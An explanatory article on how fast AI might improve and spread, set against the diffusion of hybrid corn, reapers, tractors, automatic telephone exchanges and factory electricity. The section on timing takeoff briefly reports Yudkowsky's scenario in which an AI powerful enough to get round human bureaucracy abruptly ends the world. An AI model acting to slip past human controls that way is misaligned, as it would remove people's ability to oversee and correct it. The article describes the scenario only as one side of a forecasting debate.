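# The speed of AI takeoff and diffusion compared with earlier general-purpose technologies

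## Two speeds: how fast AI improves and how fast it spreads

Steam engines, electric motors and computers each took decades to spread through the economy after inventors built the first working ones. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through people, firms and countries once it becomes available. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) use "takeoff" to mean a period in which AI goes from modest ability or influence to a great deal of it. They disagree about how long a takeoff would last and whether AI would then need decades to spread, as earlier technologies did.

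One side expects a general AI, one that can do nearly any mental task a person can, to act everywhere almost as soon as it exists. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes this view in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. On this view, AI systems do most of the work of building better AI systems within a few years. The feedback quickly produces superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually every mental task. The world changes very soon afterward, perhaps by a century's worth of technology in a decade. The view rests partly on the fact that software can be copied. *Your left brain doesn't trade with your right* argues that once one AI has mastered contract law, others can acquire the skill by receiving a copy of the relevant weights, the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned.

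The other side expects AI to spread much as electricity and the internet did. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative but expect people and organisations to determine how fast it spreads, because both change more slowly than the technology. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that general AI would not shock the economy, because diffusion takes decades.

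These positions conflict less often than their holders suppose. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject a fast takeoff, but say their case for slow economic impact would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. So someone could accept the first two steps of Williams's sequence and still agree with them about the last. The main disagreement is over whether a superintelligence would easily overcome the human and organisational obstacles that slowed earlier technologies.

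### What makes a technology general-purpose

Both sides compare AI with the same small class of inventions, called general-purpose technologies. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined these in 1995 by three properties, which Jovanovic and Rousseau restate in plain terms. A general-purpose technology spreads to most sectors, keeps improving and so keeps getting cheaper for its users, and makes it easier to invent new products and new ways of producing old ones.

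*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) explains why the last two properties matter by comparing the light bulb with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. Nearly all work needs light, so the bulb spread widely and raised output per hour as it spread. Once every workplace had bulbs, productivity stayed higher, but its growth rate fell back to its earlier level. The dynamo led factory owners to rearrange their factories, and engineers kept improving it, so each wave of gains overlapped with the next. A general-purpose technology is therefore a reason to expect a long period of faster growth, while a technology that is only widely used raises growth only until it has spread.

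Economists apply the label "general-purpose technology" to more than machines. Baily and colleagues reproduce a list of sixteen examples, from the domestication of plants to the internet, that includes writing, the three-masted sailing ship, the factory system and lean production.

Baily and colleagues judge that generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, is a general-purpose technology. It is already used in fields from customer service to chemistry, people are building new products and procedures on top of it, and successive models have matched human scores on one test after another. They also class it, like the microscope, as an invention that makes research more productive. But calling AI a general-purpose technology doesn't settle the argument about speed, because Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's definition doesn't specify a pace. Baily and colleagues warn that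 economies have historically taken a long time to absorb such technologies.

### From invention to wide use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into four steps. Invention is developing new methods, such as the large language model, a program that learns to produce text from very large amounts of it. Innovation is making products that people can use. Adoption is when a person, team or firm decides to use one. Diffusion is the wider social process by which use grows, and for a sufficiently disruptive technology it can require firms to reorganise and laws and habits to change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the same work, Narayanan gives an example of each step: language models (invention), an AI code editor built on them (innovation), individuals making simple apps with the editor (adoption), and people routinely tailoring software to themselves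 (diffusion).

AI moves at a different speed at each of these points. The natural measure of invention is how quickly AI systems' scores on hard tests rise, which can be startlingly fast. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, started with little more than the rules of chess and became better than any human within hours by playing against itself.

The speed of innovation is best measured by the time it takes to turn a working method into a working product. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this loop took more than two decades, because developers could not put many more cars on real roads until the previous round had proved safe. They make a similar point about law. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the bar exam. That score measures the method, and a law firm can learn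 little from it about whether a product built on GPT-4 could prepare a filing, a task that has no single right answer and in which much of the skill is hard to test.

Adoption also differs from diffusion, because people can adopt a technology and rarely use it. In August 2024, according to a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so seldom that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The number of users had grown very fast for a product less than two years old, but the share of hours, which is closer to what economists call intensity of use, was still very small.

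Later stages of the chain can also affect earlier ones. Users find out what a product is bad at, developers change it, and the changed product suits more users. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this loop took several decades for electricity, computers and the internet, and that a sudden advance in methods would do little to speed it up.

### Ways to time a takeoff

Most definitions of takeoff speed concern capability takeoff, the period in which AI goes from some stated level of ability to a higher one. Impact takeoff is the period in which AI's effect on output or daily life goes from small to very large. Writers often say just "takeoff" without saying which they mean.

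The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known classes in his book *Superintelligence*. His takeoff runs from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. It is slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to his chapter on the subject, gives the equation behind them:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

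The rate at which an AI system improves is optimization power, the effort going into making it smarter, divided by recalcitrance, how strongly it resists improvement. If the system begins to supply some of that effort itself, optimization power grows as the system improves. Progress then speeds up only if recalcitrance grows more slowly than that effort. The categories of takeoff speed are broad. A jump from human level to superintelligence in six months, less time than many companies take to replace their payroll software, would count only as moderate.

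Tom Davidson, who modelled takeoff for the funder Open Philanthropy, uses an earlier starting point. He measures the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by economic value, to AI that could readily do all of them. An AI able to do a fifth of the world's office work counts in full on the day it exists, even if no office has bought it. Davidson explicitly distinguished capability takeoff from impact takeoff, and his measure is of capability takeoff.

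The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) times AI progress from a milestone inside a single company, the Automated Coder, which is an AI that can replace a leading AI developer's entire coding staff. Later milestones include an AI researcher that makes the human researchers obsolete, and top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The end point is superintelligence, which the Project defines unusually precisely: the gap between the AI and the best humans must be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. This end point is harder to pin down than the start because the model tracks skill at AI research, and the Project concedes that its conversion of that skill into general ability is very rough.

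Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 to judge the speed of takeoff by world output. He calls takeoff slow if there is a complete four-year period in which output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling, takeoff is fast. An economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be far outside modern experience.

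The research group AI Impacts looked for past cases in which world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, and most likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Estimates of output that far back are rough, but a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be the first such case in about five thousand years.

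Christiano expects the pattern to continue because someone will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one, and the slightly worse one would already be raising growth almost as much. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to end in human extinction unless its builders learn to control it, argued that a forerunner with 95% of the technology might not have even 10% of the effect. His example was chimpanzees, which have most of the human brain's design but have built no nuclear plants. Christiano replied that evolution was never selecting for usefulness in the human sense, whereas AI developers aim at usefulness directly and so should reach it by degrees. Yudkowsky did not accept this, arguing that what evolution happened to produce shows how much general ability a small change in design can release.

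Yudkowsky had another objection, which matters more for the comparison with earlier technologies. He observed that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the wait is bureaucracy, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. He therefore expects world output to stay on its usual trend, with no warning in the growth figures, until an AI powerful enough to get round the bureaucracy abruptly ends the world. Although he is at the fast extreme of the debate, he relies here on the same obstacles as Narayanan and Kapoor. Unlike them, he thinks the obstacles would one day fail all at once.

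Christiano's test can also give a verdict of "fast" when AI has improved without any jump. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows why with simple arithmetic. Suppose AI workers substitute perfectly for human ones, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Count human output as 1, call AI output *a*, and let AI output multiply by *g* each year. Output first doubles within a year when

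(1 + *ga*) ÷ (1 + *a*) = 2, which gives *a* = 1 ÷ (*g* − 2).

If AI output triples every year, the one-year doubling starts when *a* is 1, and the total goes from 2 to 4. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 and the total was about 1.01, so the total nearly doubled over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output is enough to complete the doubling. Takeoff therefore narrowly counts as slow. If AI output instead grows fivefold every year, the one-year doubling starts when *a* is only a third. The total rose from 1.00 to 1.33 over the previous four years, which is far from doubling even with some human growth added. Takeoff is now fast, even though AI output grew at a constant rate in both cases.

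### One timeline, two speeds

A hypothetical timeline shows how far the measures can diverge. At the start of year 1, AI can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks. An Automated Coder arrives at the start of year 2, AI reaches human level at every cognitive task at the start of year 3, and superintelligence follows six months later. Meanwhile, firms hand over work to AI as fast as their managers, customers and regulators allow.

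| Start of year | Cognitive tasks AI could readily do | Cognitive tasks AI actually does | World output (year 1 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 100 |
| 2 | 45% | 4% | 103 |
| 3 | 100% | 7% | 106 |
| 8 | 100% | 20% | 135 |
| 15 | 100% | 55% | 232 |
| 19 | 100% | 95% | 481 |

Takeoff lasts two years by Davidson's measure. The progression from Automated Coder to superintelligence takes eighteen months. Bostrom's interval lasts six months, which he would class as a moderate takeoff. All three periods are short compared with those of any earlier general-purpose technology, and an AI developer living through them would feel that everything had happened at once.

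In the year superintelligence arrives, an economist would see AI doing about 7% of the cognitive work and output that has been growing at its usual 3%. The share of tasks that AI actually does takes eleven years to climb from 20% to 95%. Output doubles between years 15 and 19, before it has doubled within any single year, so takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. The developer and the economist could both be correct while appearing to contradict each other, because the developer would be describing AI's capability, which took off quickly, and the economist its impact, which took off slowly.

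If the firms instead hand over nearly everything during year 4, and output doubles that year, the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test because no four-year doubling came first. The column for what AI could do is unchanged, so every capability measure gives the same result as before.

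## How fast earlier technologies spread

Real farms, firms and households have adopted some technologies faster than firms adopt AI in that hypothetical timeline, and others much more slowly. Economists have been measuring adoption speeds since the 1950s, and their records can also be used to test the popular belief that every technology spreads faster than the one before.

### The S-shaped curve

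The share of people using a successful technology usually rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off, forming an S-shaped curve. The economist Zvi Griliches used this pattern to measure adoption. His paper *Hybrid Corn* (1957) studied how American farmers switched to seed from crosses between specially inbred lines of corn. Seed growers could multiply their output each year, but farmers planted a limited amount of corn, so growth had to slow as hybrids made up more of the crop. Farmers also needed time to decide whether to adopt an uncertain new product.

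Economists have since developed two main kinds of explanation, which Fink, Menéndez and Raffo describe in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, written for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO). In the first, a technology spreads like an infection. People learn about it from its users, so adoption grows fastest when there are many users and many people who have yet to learn. In the second, potential adopters differ. A machine that pays for itself in a large factory might lose money in a small workshop, and each owner buys only when the machine becomes good enough or cheap enough. If most owners have similar needs, a few buy early, most buy later at around the same time, and a few hold out. Cabral, in *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe*, credits the economist Paul David with an unpublished 1969 model in which such differences produce the S-curve. The distinction matters because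 better information would speed up adoption in the first case but wouldn't persuade a workshop owner who would lose money on the machine.

Griliches summarised each region's history with the logistic curve:

P(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀)))

P(t) is the share of corn acreage under hybrid seed in year t. K is the ceiling at which the share levels off, b sets the speed, t₀ is the year in which the share reaches half the ceiling, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The share grows at a rate proportional to P times K − P, the gap between the share and its ceiling.

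The steep part of the curve, from 10% to 90% of the ceiling K, lasts about 4.4/b years. P equals 10% of K when e^(−b(t − t₀)) equals 9, which happens ln 9 ÷ b years before the midpoint, or about 2.2/b. The curve is symmetric, so P reaches 90% of K about 2.2/b years after the midpoint.

In Iowa, hybrid corn went from 6% of corn acreage in 1935 to 90% in 1940. On a logistic curve, ln(P ÷ (K − P)) rises by b every year, where P is the share of acreage planted with hybrids and K is its ceiling. With a ceiling of 100%, this expression rose from −2.75 to 2.20 in Iowa over those five years, so b was about 1 and hybrids took about 4.4 years to go from 10% to 90% of acreage. A region where b was 0.5 would have needed almost nine years.

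The curve describes adoption in each region by a starting date, a speed and a ceiling, and Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, traced all three largely to profit. Seed companies first entered the areas where they could sell most, so hybrids reached a tenth of the corn in parts of Iowa in 1936 but in parts of Alabama only after 1948. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20% more than ordinary seed almost everywhere, so farmers on productive land gained more bushels per acre and switched faster. In the western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, where yields were low and unreliable, use levelled off at 30 to 60% because hybrids were profitable only on the better or irrigated land.

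A weakness of the logistic formula is that use rises simply because time passes. Griliches later wrote that he had never been entirely happy with this and had tried a version in which better seed and lower prices drove adoption. A curve fitted to past data can't by itself show how quickly people would adopt something that improved much faster.

### The wait before a technology arrives

The five-year figure for Iowa also leaves out the years before the climb began. In 1918, the plant breeder Donald Jones proposed the method that made hybrid seed practical, about 17 years before the climb. The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given place.

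Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Few countries have records of what share of firms used each technology, so Comin and Hobijn relied on totals such as the tonnage of steamships or the number of computers. Leaving aside adjustments for national income and income per head, their equation is:

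ln(amount in use) = A + gt + c × ln(t − T)

A is a level particular to the country, g is a steady growth rate, c is the strength of the early burst of growth, and T is the year the technology arrived. The last term adds c ÷ (t − T) to the growth rate, so it adds ten times as much five years after arrival as fifty years after. If a country's curve is flattening quickly, the technology probably arrived there recently. Comin and Hobijn estimated g and c from American data, then searched for the T that best fitted the curve for each of the other countries. The lag is T minus the year of invention.

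The 2008 draft dates the invention of steam and motor ships to an American patent of 1788 and estimates that they arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. Foreign steamships had been calling at Nigerian ports for a century by 1959, but the estimate is based on the growth curve of Nigeria's own fleet, not on a record of the first ship.

The average lag was 45 years in the published version and 47 in the draft. In the draft, lags had a standard deviation of 39 years. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries for only 18%.

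Countries also adopted newer technologies sooner after their invention, with the lag shrinking by an average of 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so the acceleration began long before computers. Comin and Hobijn point out that the lag can't keep shrinking at that pace forever. For 394 of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology, the estimated arrival date was more than ten years before the invention. Comin and Hobijn drew their conclusions from the 836 combinations with plausible and precise estimates.

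### Arriving early, used little

A technology can reach a country and stay rare there. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries to separate when a technology arrives from how intensively it is used. A longer lag before arrival shifts a country's curve to the right, while less intensive use shifts the whole curve down, after adjusting for richer countries buying more of everything.

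New technologies used to reach Western countries much sooner than other countries, but that gap has narrowed. According to the trend lines, a technology invented in 1820 would have taken about 37 years to reach a Western country and 79 to reach a country elsewhere, compared with about 11 and 15 years for one invented in 1980. Over the same period, the gap in how intensively countries used new technologies widened. Non-Western countries would have used the 1820 technology at about 55% of the Western level, but the 1980 one at only about 25%.

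The table gives Comin and Mestieri's averages for some of the technologies. The intensity column covers all the countries in their sample, including Western ones.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average adoption lag (years) | Average intensity of use (Western level = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83% |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75% |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 46 | 71% |
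| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Tractors | 1892 | 57 | 30% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

The trend in lags is much clearer than the trend in intensity. Outside the West, the date of invention explains 41% of the variation in lags (on a logarithmic scale) but only 11% of the variation in intensity. The gaps in intensity are wider for cars and tractors than for computers, which were invented almost a century later.

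Even so, the gap in use had a large effect on incomes in Comin and Mestieri's model. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In the model, the way technologies spread accounts for about three quarters of that increase. Much of the effect came from late arrival in the nineteenth century and from low intensity of use in the twentieth.

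*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, an earlier paper by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that countries' levels of use converge by about 4% a year within a typical technology. This result and Comin and Mestieri's can both hold, because the 4% figure measures convergence as one technology ages, while Comin and Mestieri compare one technology with the next. A poor country can catch up steadily with each technology and still end up further behind with cars than it did with the telegraph.

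### Personal computers and the internet

Comin and Hobijn date the personal computer from 1973, the year of the first computer built around a microprocessor (a processor on a single chip). They date the internet from 1983, when its networks switched to TCP/IP, the shared rules for exchanging data. Few households had any use for either at the time. IBM did not launch its PC until 1981, and the World Wide Web did not open to the public until 1991.

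American workplaces took up computers before homes did. US Census Bureau surveys show that about a quarter of workers used a computer at work in 1984, when 8% of households owned one. By 1997, about half of workers used one at work and 37% of households owned one. Computers reached half of American homes in 2000, 27 years after the first microprocessor-based computer. Iowa's farmers had earlier switched almost entirely to hybrid corn in five years, but that switch needed much simpler equipment and clearly raised yields.

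The internet spread through American homes faster than the computer had. The share of households with internet rose from 18% in 1997 to 50% in 2001, an increase that had taken roughly nine years for computers. Most home users in those years dialled in over telephone lines, using a network that telephone companies had been building for more than a century. Many also already owned a computer, which they had bought for other reasons. Before ordinary families would buy computers, they had needed electricity at home, software worth buying and years of falling chip prices.

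Computers and the internet reached poorer countries quickly by historical standards. Comin and Mestieri estimate adoption lags of 11 to 17 years for computers and 3 to 9 years for the internet, excluding the earliest and latest tenth of countries. According to Fink and colleagues, Vietnam had as many computers per person by 1994 as the United States had in 1980. The telegraph reached sub-Saharan Africa 30 years later than it reached the average country, but the newest technologies in Comin and Hobijn's sample arrived there only a year or two late.

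But in the tenth of countries that used the internet least, intensity of use was below 17% of the Western level. As the table shows, many countries had few telephone lines, which left them few ways to get online. In an earlier study, Comin and Hobijn found that the most important influences on how fast a country took up new technologies were its adoption of predecessor technologies, its people's education and skills, its type of government and its openness to trade. Mobile networks later let poorer countries get online without telephone lines, but companies had to build those networks too. In 2023, only 12% of Africans had access to 5G, the latest generation, compared with 74% of Europeans.

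### Does every technology spread faster than the last?

Average adoption lags have fallen for two centuries, but some new technologies have spread more slowly than older ones. Tractors took longer to reach the average country than telephones, electricity or cars, all of which came earlier. Fink and colleagues, who added newer technologies to Comin and Mestieri's list, estimate an average lag of two years for 4G mobile networks, 51 for the telegraph and 56 for solar power. Electric cars took 37 years, almost as long as petrol cars.

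Seeds are another exception. Genetically modified cotton took about ten years to cover 80% of American cotton land, according to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026). Some six decades earlier, hybrid corn passed that level in Iowa within five years. Iowa was ideal corn country and the rest of the United States took longer, so the comparison overstates how much faster corn spread. But modified crops also face a regulatory hurdle that hybrid corn did not, and take 16.5 years on average to get from discovery to approval. South Africa, with a more streamlined approval process, reached 80% in five years.

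The downward trend may also be partly due to the choice of technologies. Comin and Mestieri picked ones with good data from both rich and poor countries. A technology from the 1970s could qualify only if it had spread widely by the early 2000s, whereas one from the 1820s had almost two centuries to do so. Slow recent technologies were therefore likely to be missing. Fink and colleagues later added solar power and electric cars, both of which spread slowly.

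The measured lag also depends on the invention date the analyst chooses. Comin and Hobijn estimate the year of arrival from the adoption curve, so moving the invention date by ten years changes the lag by ten years. An average lag of six years from 1983 puts the internet's arrival in the typical country in 1989, two years before the public could use the Web. Dating the internet from 1969, when engineers connected the first computers of its forerunner, ARPANET, would raise the lag to 20 years. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a General Motors prototype of 1973, although drivers were buying electric cars in the 1890s.

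The choice of start date matters even more for steam. Roots of Progress (2024) starts with Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, which pumped water out of mines. Engineers needed about a century to make engines light and efficient enough for ships and locomotives. Measured from Newcomen's engine, the average lag for steamships would be 186 years instead of 110. Steam's productivity gains came only after 1830 (Kishtainy, *A New Industrial Revolution?*, 2025).

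Comparisons between old and new technologies often measure them in different units. The foreword to WIPO's report compares the decades the telegraph took to spread worldwide with the one month ChatGPT took to reach 100 million users, which measures spread across countries for the telegraph but the number of people for ChatGPT. WIPO also offers a closer match, in which the telegraph took about four decades to reach countries around the world and ChatGPT took a few days. But the telegraph's spread is still measured from its invention, while ChatGPT's is measured from the release of a finished product that people could open on devices they already had.

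Measures of access can overstate how much people use a technology. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use 4G at 135% of the intensity of advanced ones, which would reverse the old divergence. But their data include everyone living within reach of a 4G signal, even those who have no phone or can't afford the service. Griliches met a similar problem in Iowa. Almost no farmer planted all his corn with hybrid seed the first time he tried it, so the number of farmers who had tried hybrids rose well ahead of the share of land planted with them.

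## Why farms, telephone exchanges and factories took decades to mechanise

Farmers could try hybrid corn on a few acres before committing to it, but they had to buy a harvesting machine whole. Many of the machines that replaced human and animal labour were large and costly, and buyers recovered the cost only if they had enough work for the machine or if the labour it saved was expensive enough. Economists call this break-even point a threshold. Other machines were worth buying early, but their owners got the full benefit only after rebuilding workplaces, retraining staff and changing procedures. These changes, which economists call complementary investment, could cost more than the machines themselves.

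### A machine too big for the farm

Before the mechanical reaper, American farmers cut wheat by hand with a cradle, a scythe fitted with a frame to catch the stalks. Obed Hussey patented a horse-drawn reaper in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick patented another in 1834, but farmers did not buy reapers in large numbers until the mid-1850s. McCormick sold two in 1840, 29 in 1843 and more than 5,000 in 1859 (Rhodes 2016, *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper*).

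The traditional explanation for the surge was the Crimean War, which cut Russian grain exports and raised the price of wheat. In 1966 Paul David argued instead that most farms had been too small. A reaper cost the same whether it cut ten acres or a hundred, but the wages it saved grew with every acre. So there was a break-even acreage:

threshold acreage = yearly cost of the machine ÷ (days of labour saved per acre × daily wage)

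Suppose a reaper costs $130 and lasts ten years. Each year its owner loses 10% of the price to wear and 3% to interest (6% on the half of the price that is tied up on average), or about $17. If the machine saves 0.27 of a day's work per acre and the daily wage is $1.35, the owner saves about 36 cents an acre and needs about 46 acres of grain to break even. If the wage rises to $1.77 and the reaper's price stays the same, about 35 acres are enough.

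These round numbers give results close to David's. According to *Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah*, a study of reaper sales in and around Virginia, David put the threshold at about 46 acres at the start of the 1850s, 21 acres more than the average farm had in wheat. Over the next four years the gap shrank to 5 acres, because Midwestern farms were growing and railway building had made labour more expensive relative to reapers.

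Even then, the average farm was too small. Adoption could still surge because farms varied in size, and a falling threshold reached the larger ones first. David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, sets out the general case, in which the share of adopters at any moment is the share of farms above the threshold. For one common type of size distribution, this share is

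1 ÷ (1 + (z ÷ m)^γ)

where z is the threshold, m is the acreage of the middle-sized farm, and γ is larger the more tightly farms cluster around that size. With m at 25 acres and γ at 3, a threshold of 46 acres brings in 14% of farms, 35 acres brings in 27%, 25 acres brings in half and 15 acres brings in 82%.

If the threshold falls by a constant percentage each year, the share of adopters follows the same logistic curve that Griliches fitted to hybrid corn. The curve's speed, b, is γ times the yearly rate at which the threshold falls. If the threshold falls 5% a year, b is 0.15, and adoption takes about 29 years to go from 10% to 90%. Every farmer in this model knows about the machine from the start and buys it as soon as it becomes profitable. David points out that b in this model does not measure how profitable the machine is, although Griliches had explained differences in b by differences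 in profit.

David thinks the same reasoning applies to hybrid corn. To get the most from the seed, a farmer needed fertiliser and tanks to hold it, more water, and a way to control the weeds that the fertiliser would also feed. He also needed enough cash or credit to buy new seed after a failed harvest. A farmer who understood hybrid corn well could therefore still have good reason not to plant it.

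Expected improvements can hold buyers back too. In a model that David developed with Trond Olsen, a firm considering a long-lasting machine should buy once

yearly benefit ≥ interest rate × price + expected fall in price over the year

If the interest rate is 5% and the price of a $1,000 machine is steady, a firm should buy the machine if it would gain at least $50 a year from it. If the price is falling by 15% a year, the firm should wait unless it would gain at least $200 a year, because waiting a year saves $150 on the purchase as well as $50 in interest. Rapid progress therefore lets more firms afford a machine but also gives them a reason to delay buying it. The delay can also slow the progress, since manufacturers learn to make a machine more cheaply by making and selling it.

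### Neighbours with one reaper

Many farmers shared or hired reapers, although David's threshold assumed that each farmer bought a machine for his own grain alone. In *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870* (1975), the economic historian Alan Olmstead took a random sample from McCormick's sales ledgers and found that 24% of the reapers sold in 1854 and 23% of those sold in 1859 had joint buyers. Other farmers bought a reaper alone and cut their neighbours' grain for a fee. McCormick's advertisements claimed that many owners had earned back the price in a year this way. Advertisements are weak evidence, but farmers' diaries also describe shared and hired machines.

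Olmstead also disputed the figures behind the threshold. Estimates from the time often gave reapers a life of about five years, and sellers' credit terms implied interest rates well above 6%. In the example above, a five-year life and 10% interest would raise the yearly cost from 13% of the price to 25%, and the threshold from 46 acres to 89. Olmstead (1979), in *The Diffusion of the Reaper*, estimates that revising two of David's assumptions raises the threshold by about 93%. With a threshold that high, very few farmers would have found it worthwhile to buy a reaper for their own use in the 1850s, yet thousands did.

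Later evidence on who bought reapers supports Olmstead. In *Beyond the Threshold*, Olmstead and Rhode (1995) found a surprisingly large number of small farmers among the early purchasers, and credited local markets and cooperative exchanges for reaper services with speeding adoption. Scale still mattered, because a reaper had to cut enough grain to cover its cost. But that grain could come from any farm the reaper could reach during the short harvest, not just its owner's.

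The reaper was also a much better machine by the time farmers took it up. Pomfret (1974), in *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, applied the threshold to Ontario, where reapers spread about a decade later than in the United States. He compared it with the full range of farm sizes instead of the average, and his estimates followed the actual course of adoption. He then estimated how many reapers farmers would have bought if particular conditions had not changed, and found that improved designs had mattered most, followed by larger grain acreages, then wages and machine prices. The self-raking reaper, for example, needed one operator instead of two. Changes in wages or farm size, which had once made little difference, had a much greater effect when the threshold reached sizes that were common among farms.

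Pomfret assumed that Ontario farmers did not share reapers. He had found no record of sharing, though he conceded that the case was far from proven. If farmers did share, his model would predict too few machines.

Prices during the American Civil War also suggest that progress by manufacturers mattered. Sales of reapers and mowers rose from about 125,000 in the five years before the war to about 250,000 between 1861 and 1865. Historians had usually attributed the increase to a shortage of farm workers, but the resulting demand should have raised prices. In *The Civil War as a Catalyst of Technological Change in Agriculture*, Olmstead found that advertised prices barely moved until 1864, even though the prices McCormick paid for pig iron and coal almost tripled. He also points out that replacing workers with a reaper required horses, which the army was taking in enormous numbers.

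### Tractors had to wait for higher wages

Farmers could buy petrol tractors from the 1890s, but only about 4% of American farms had one in 1920. The share reached about 23% in 1940 and 47% in 1950. Many farmers kept working with horses for half a century after tractors appeared, and economists often attributed this to obstacles such as a lack of credit or information.

The economists Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri tested whether any such obstacle was needed to explain the delay. In their model, farmers choose the cheapest mix of land, labour, horses and tractors each year, and can rent any amount of each. They don't lack information, and the size of a farm makes no difference. When Manuelli and Seshadri entered actual prices, wages and interest rates from 1910 to 1960, the model closely reproduced the slow spread of the tractor.

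They attribute the delay to the quality of early tractors and to low farm wages. Tractors kept improving, so a farmer who decided against buying one in 1920 was turning down a much worse machine than those sold a generation later. International Harvester's Farmall of 1924, for example, could work between rows of growing corn, which earlier tractors were poorly suited to do. Wages mattered even more. Farming with horses took much more labour than farming with tractors, but the extra hours cost little while labour was cheap. Farm wages fell in the Depression, then rose steeply in the 1940s and made horses too expensive to work with.

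Horses also became cheaper as tractors spread. A mature farm horse needed about three acres of cropland for its feed, according to *Reshaping the Landscape*, a history of American agricultural development. Each horse a farmer gave up freed that land for other crops and reduced demand for horses and feed. The lower prices gave farmers who still used horses a reason to keep them.

Manuelli and Seshadri's model shows that wages and tractor quality could account for the delay, but it does not rule out a role for farm size. In practice, few farmers could rent a tractor by the hour, and larger farms were more likely to buy one. Farmers who owned tractors then tended to enlarge their farms, although this effect was weaker than the effect of farm size on buying.

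### Telephone exchanges without operators

A large company with plenty of capital could be just as slow to mechanise. Early telephone operators connected each call by plugging a cord into a switchboard. Almon Strowger patented an automatic switch in 1891, and a small exchange in Indiana began using his system the following year. AT&T, whose Bell System ran most American telephones, did not begin automating its exchanges in earnest until 1919. About a third of its telephones had dials by 1930 and more than half by 1940, but it did not close its last manual exchange until 1978.

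The economic historians James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross trace part of this delay to the size a city had to reach before automatic switching saved money. The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of subscribers, from 4,950 pairs among 100 subscribers to about 50 million among 10,000. In a big city, one switchboard could not reach every line, so many calls had to pass through two exchanges and two operators. Manual switching therefore cost more per call as a city grew. Automatic exchanges were expensive to install but handled large numbers much better, so they became worthwhile in large cities first, and later in smaller places as these gained subscribers and the equipment improved.

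The threshold does not explain why AT&T waited almost thirty years to start in the large cities. Feigenbaum and Gross found that operators did much more than connect calls. They looked up numbers, timed calls for billing, noticed faults and helped confused customers, and the company had built its other procedures around them. Before AT&T could remove the operators, it had to give subscribers new telephones and teach them to dial. It also had to assign numbers that a machine could interpret, print new directories and change how it charged for calls. Its engineers had to adapt the switch to a network in which automatic and manual exchanges would need to work together for decades.

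Connecting a call looked like a single, narrow task, but AT&T was slow to mechanise it partly because the company first had to find another way to do everything else its operators did.

### From the central shaft to one motor per machine

American factories had to make even larger changes before they benefited fully from electricity. David described those changes in a 1990 paper on the dynamo and the computer, drawing on work by the historian Warren Devine. The economist Robin Hanson has since cited this kind of history to argue against forecasts that AI will bring rapid change.

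In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long iron shaft that ran below the ceiling. Belts and pulleys carried the motion to other shafts and down to each machine. All the shafts turned whenever any machine was in use, and a broken belt or a repair could stop a whole section. Long shafts wasted power in friction, so owners stacked the work on several floors and put the machines that needed the most power close to the engine. The buildings needed strong frames to carry the shafts and machinery.

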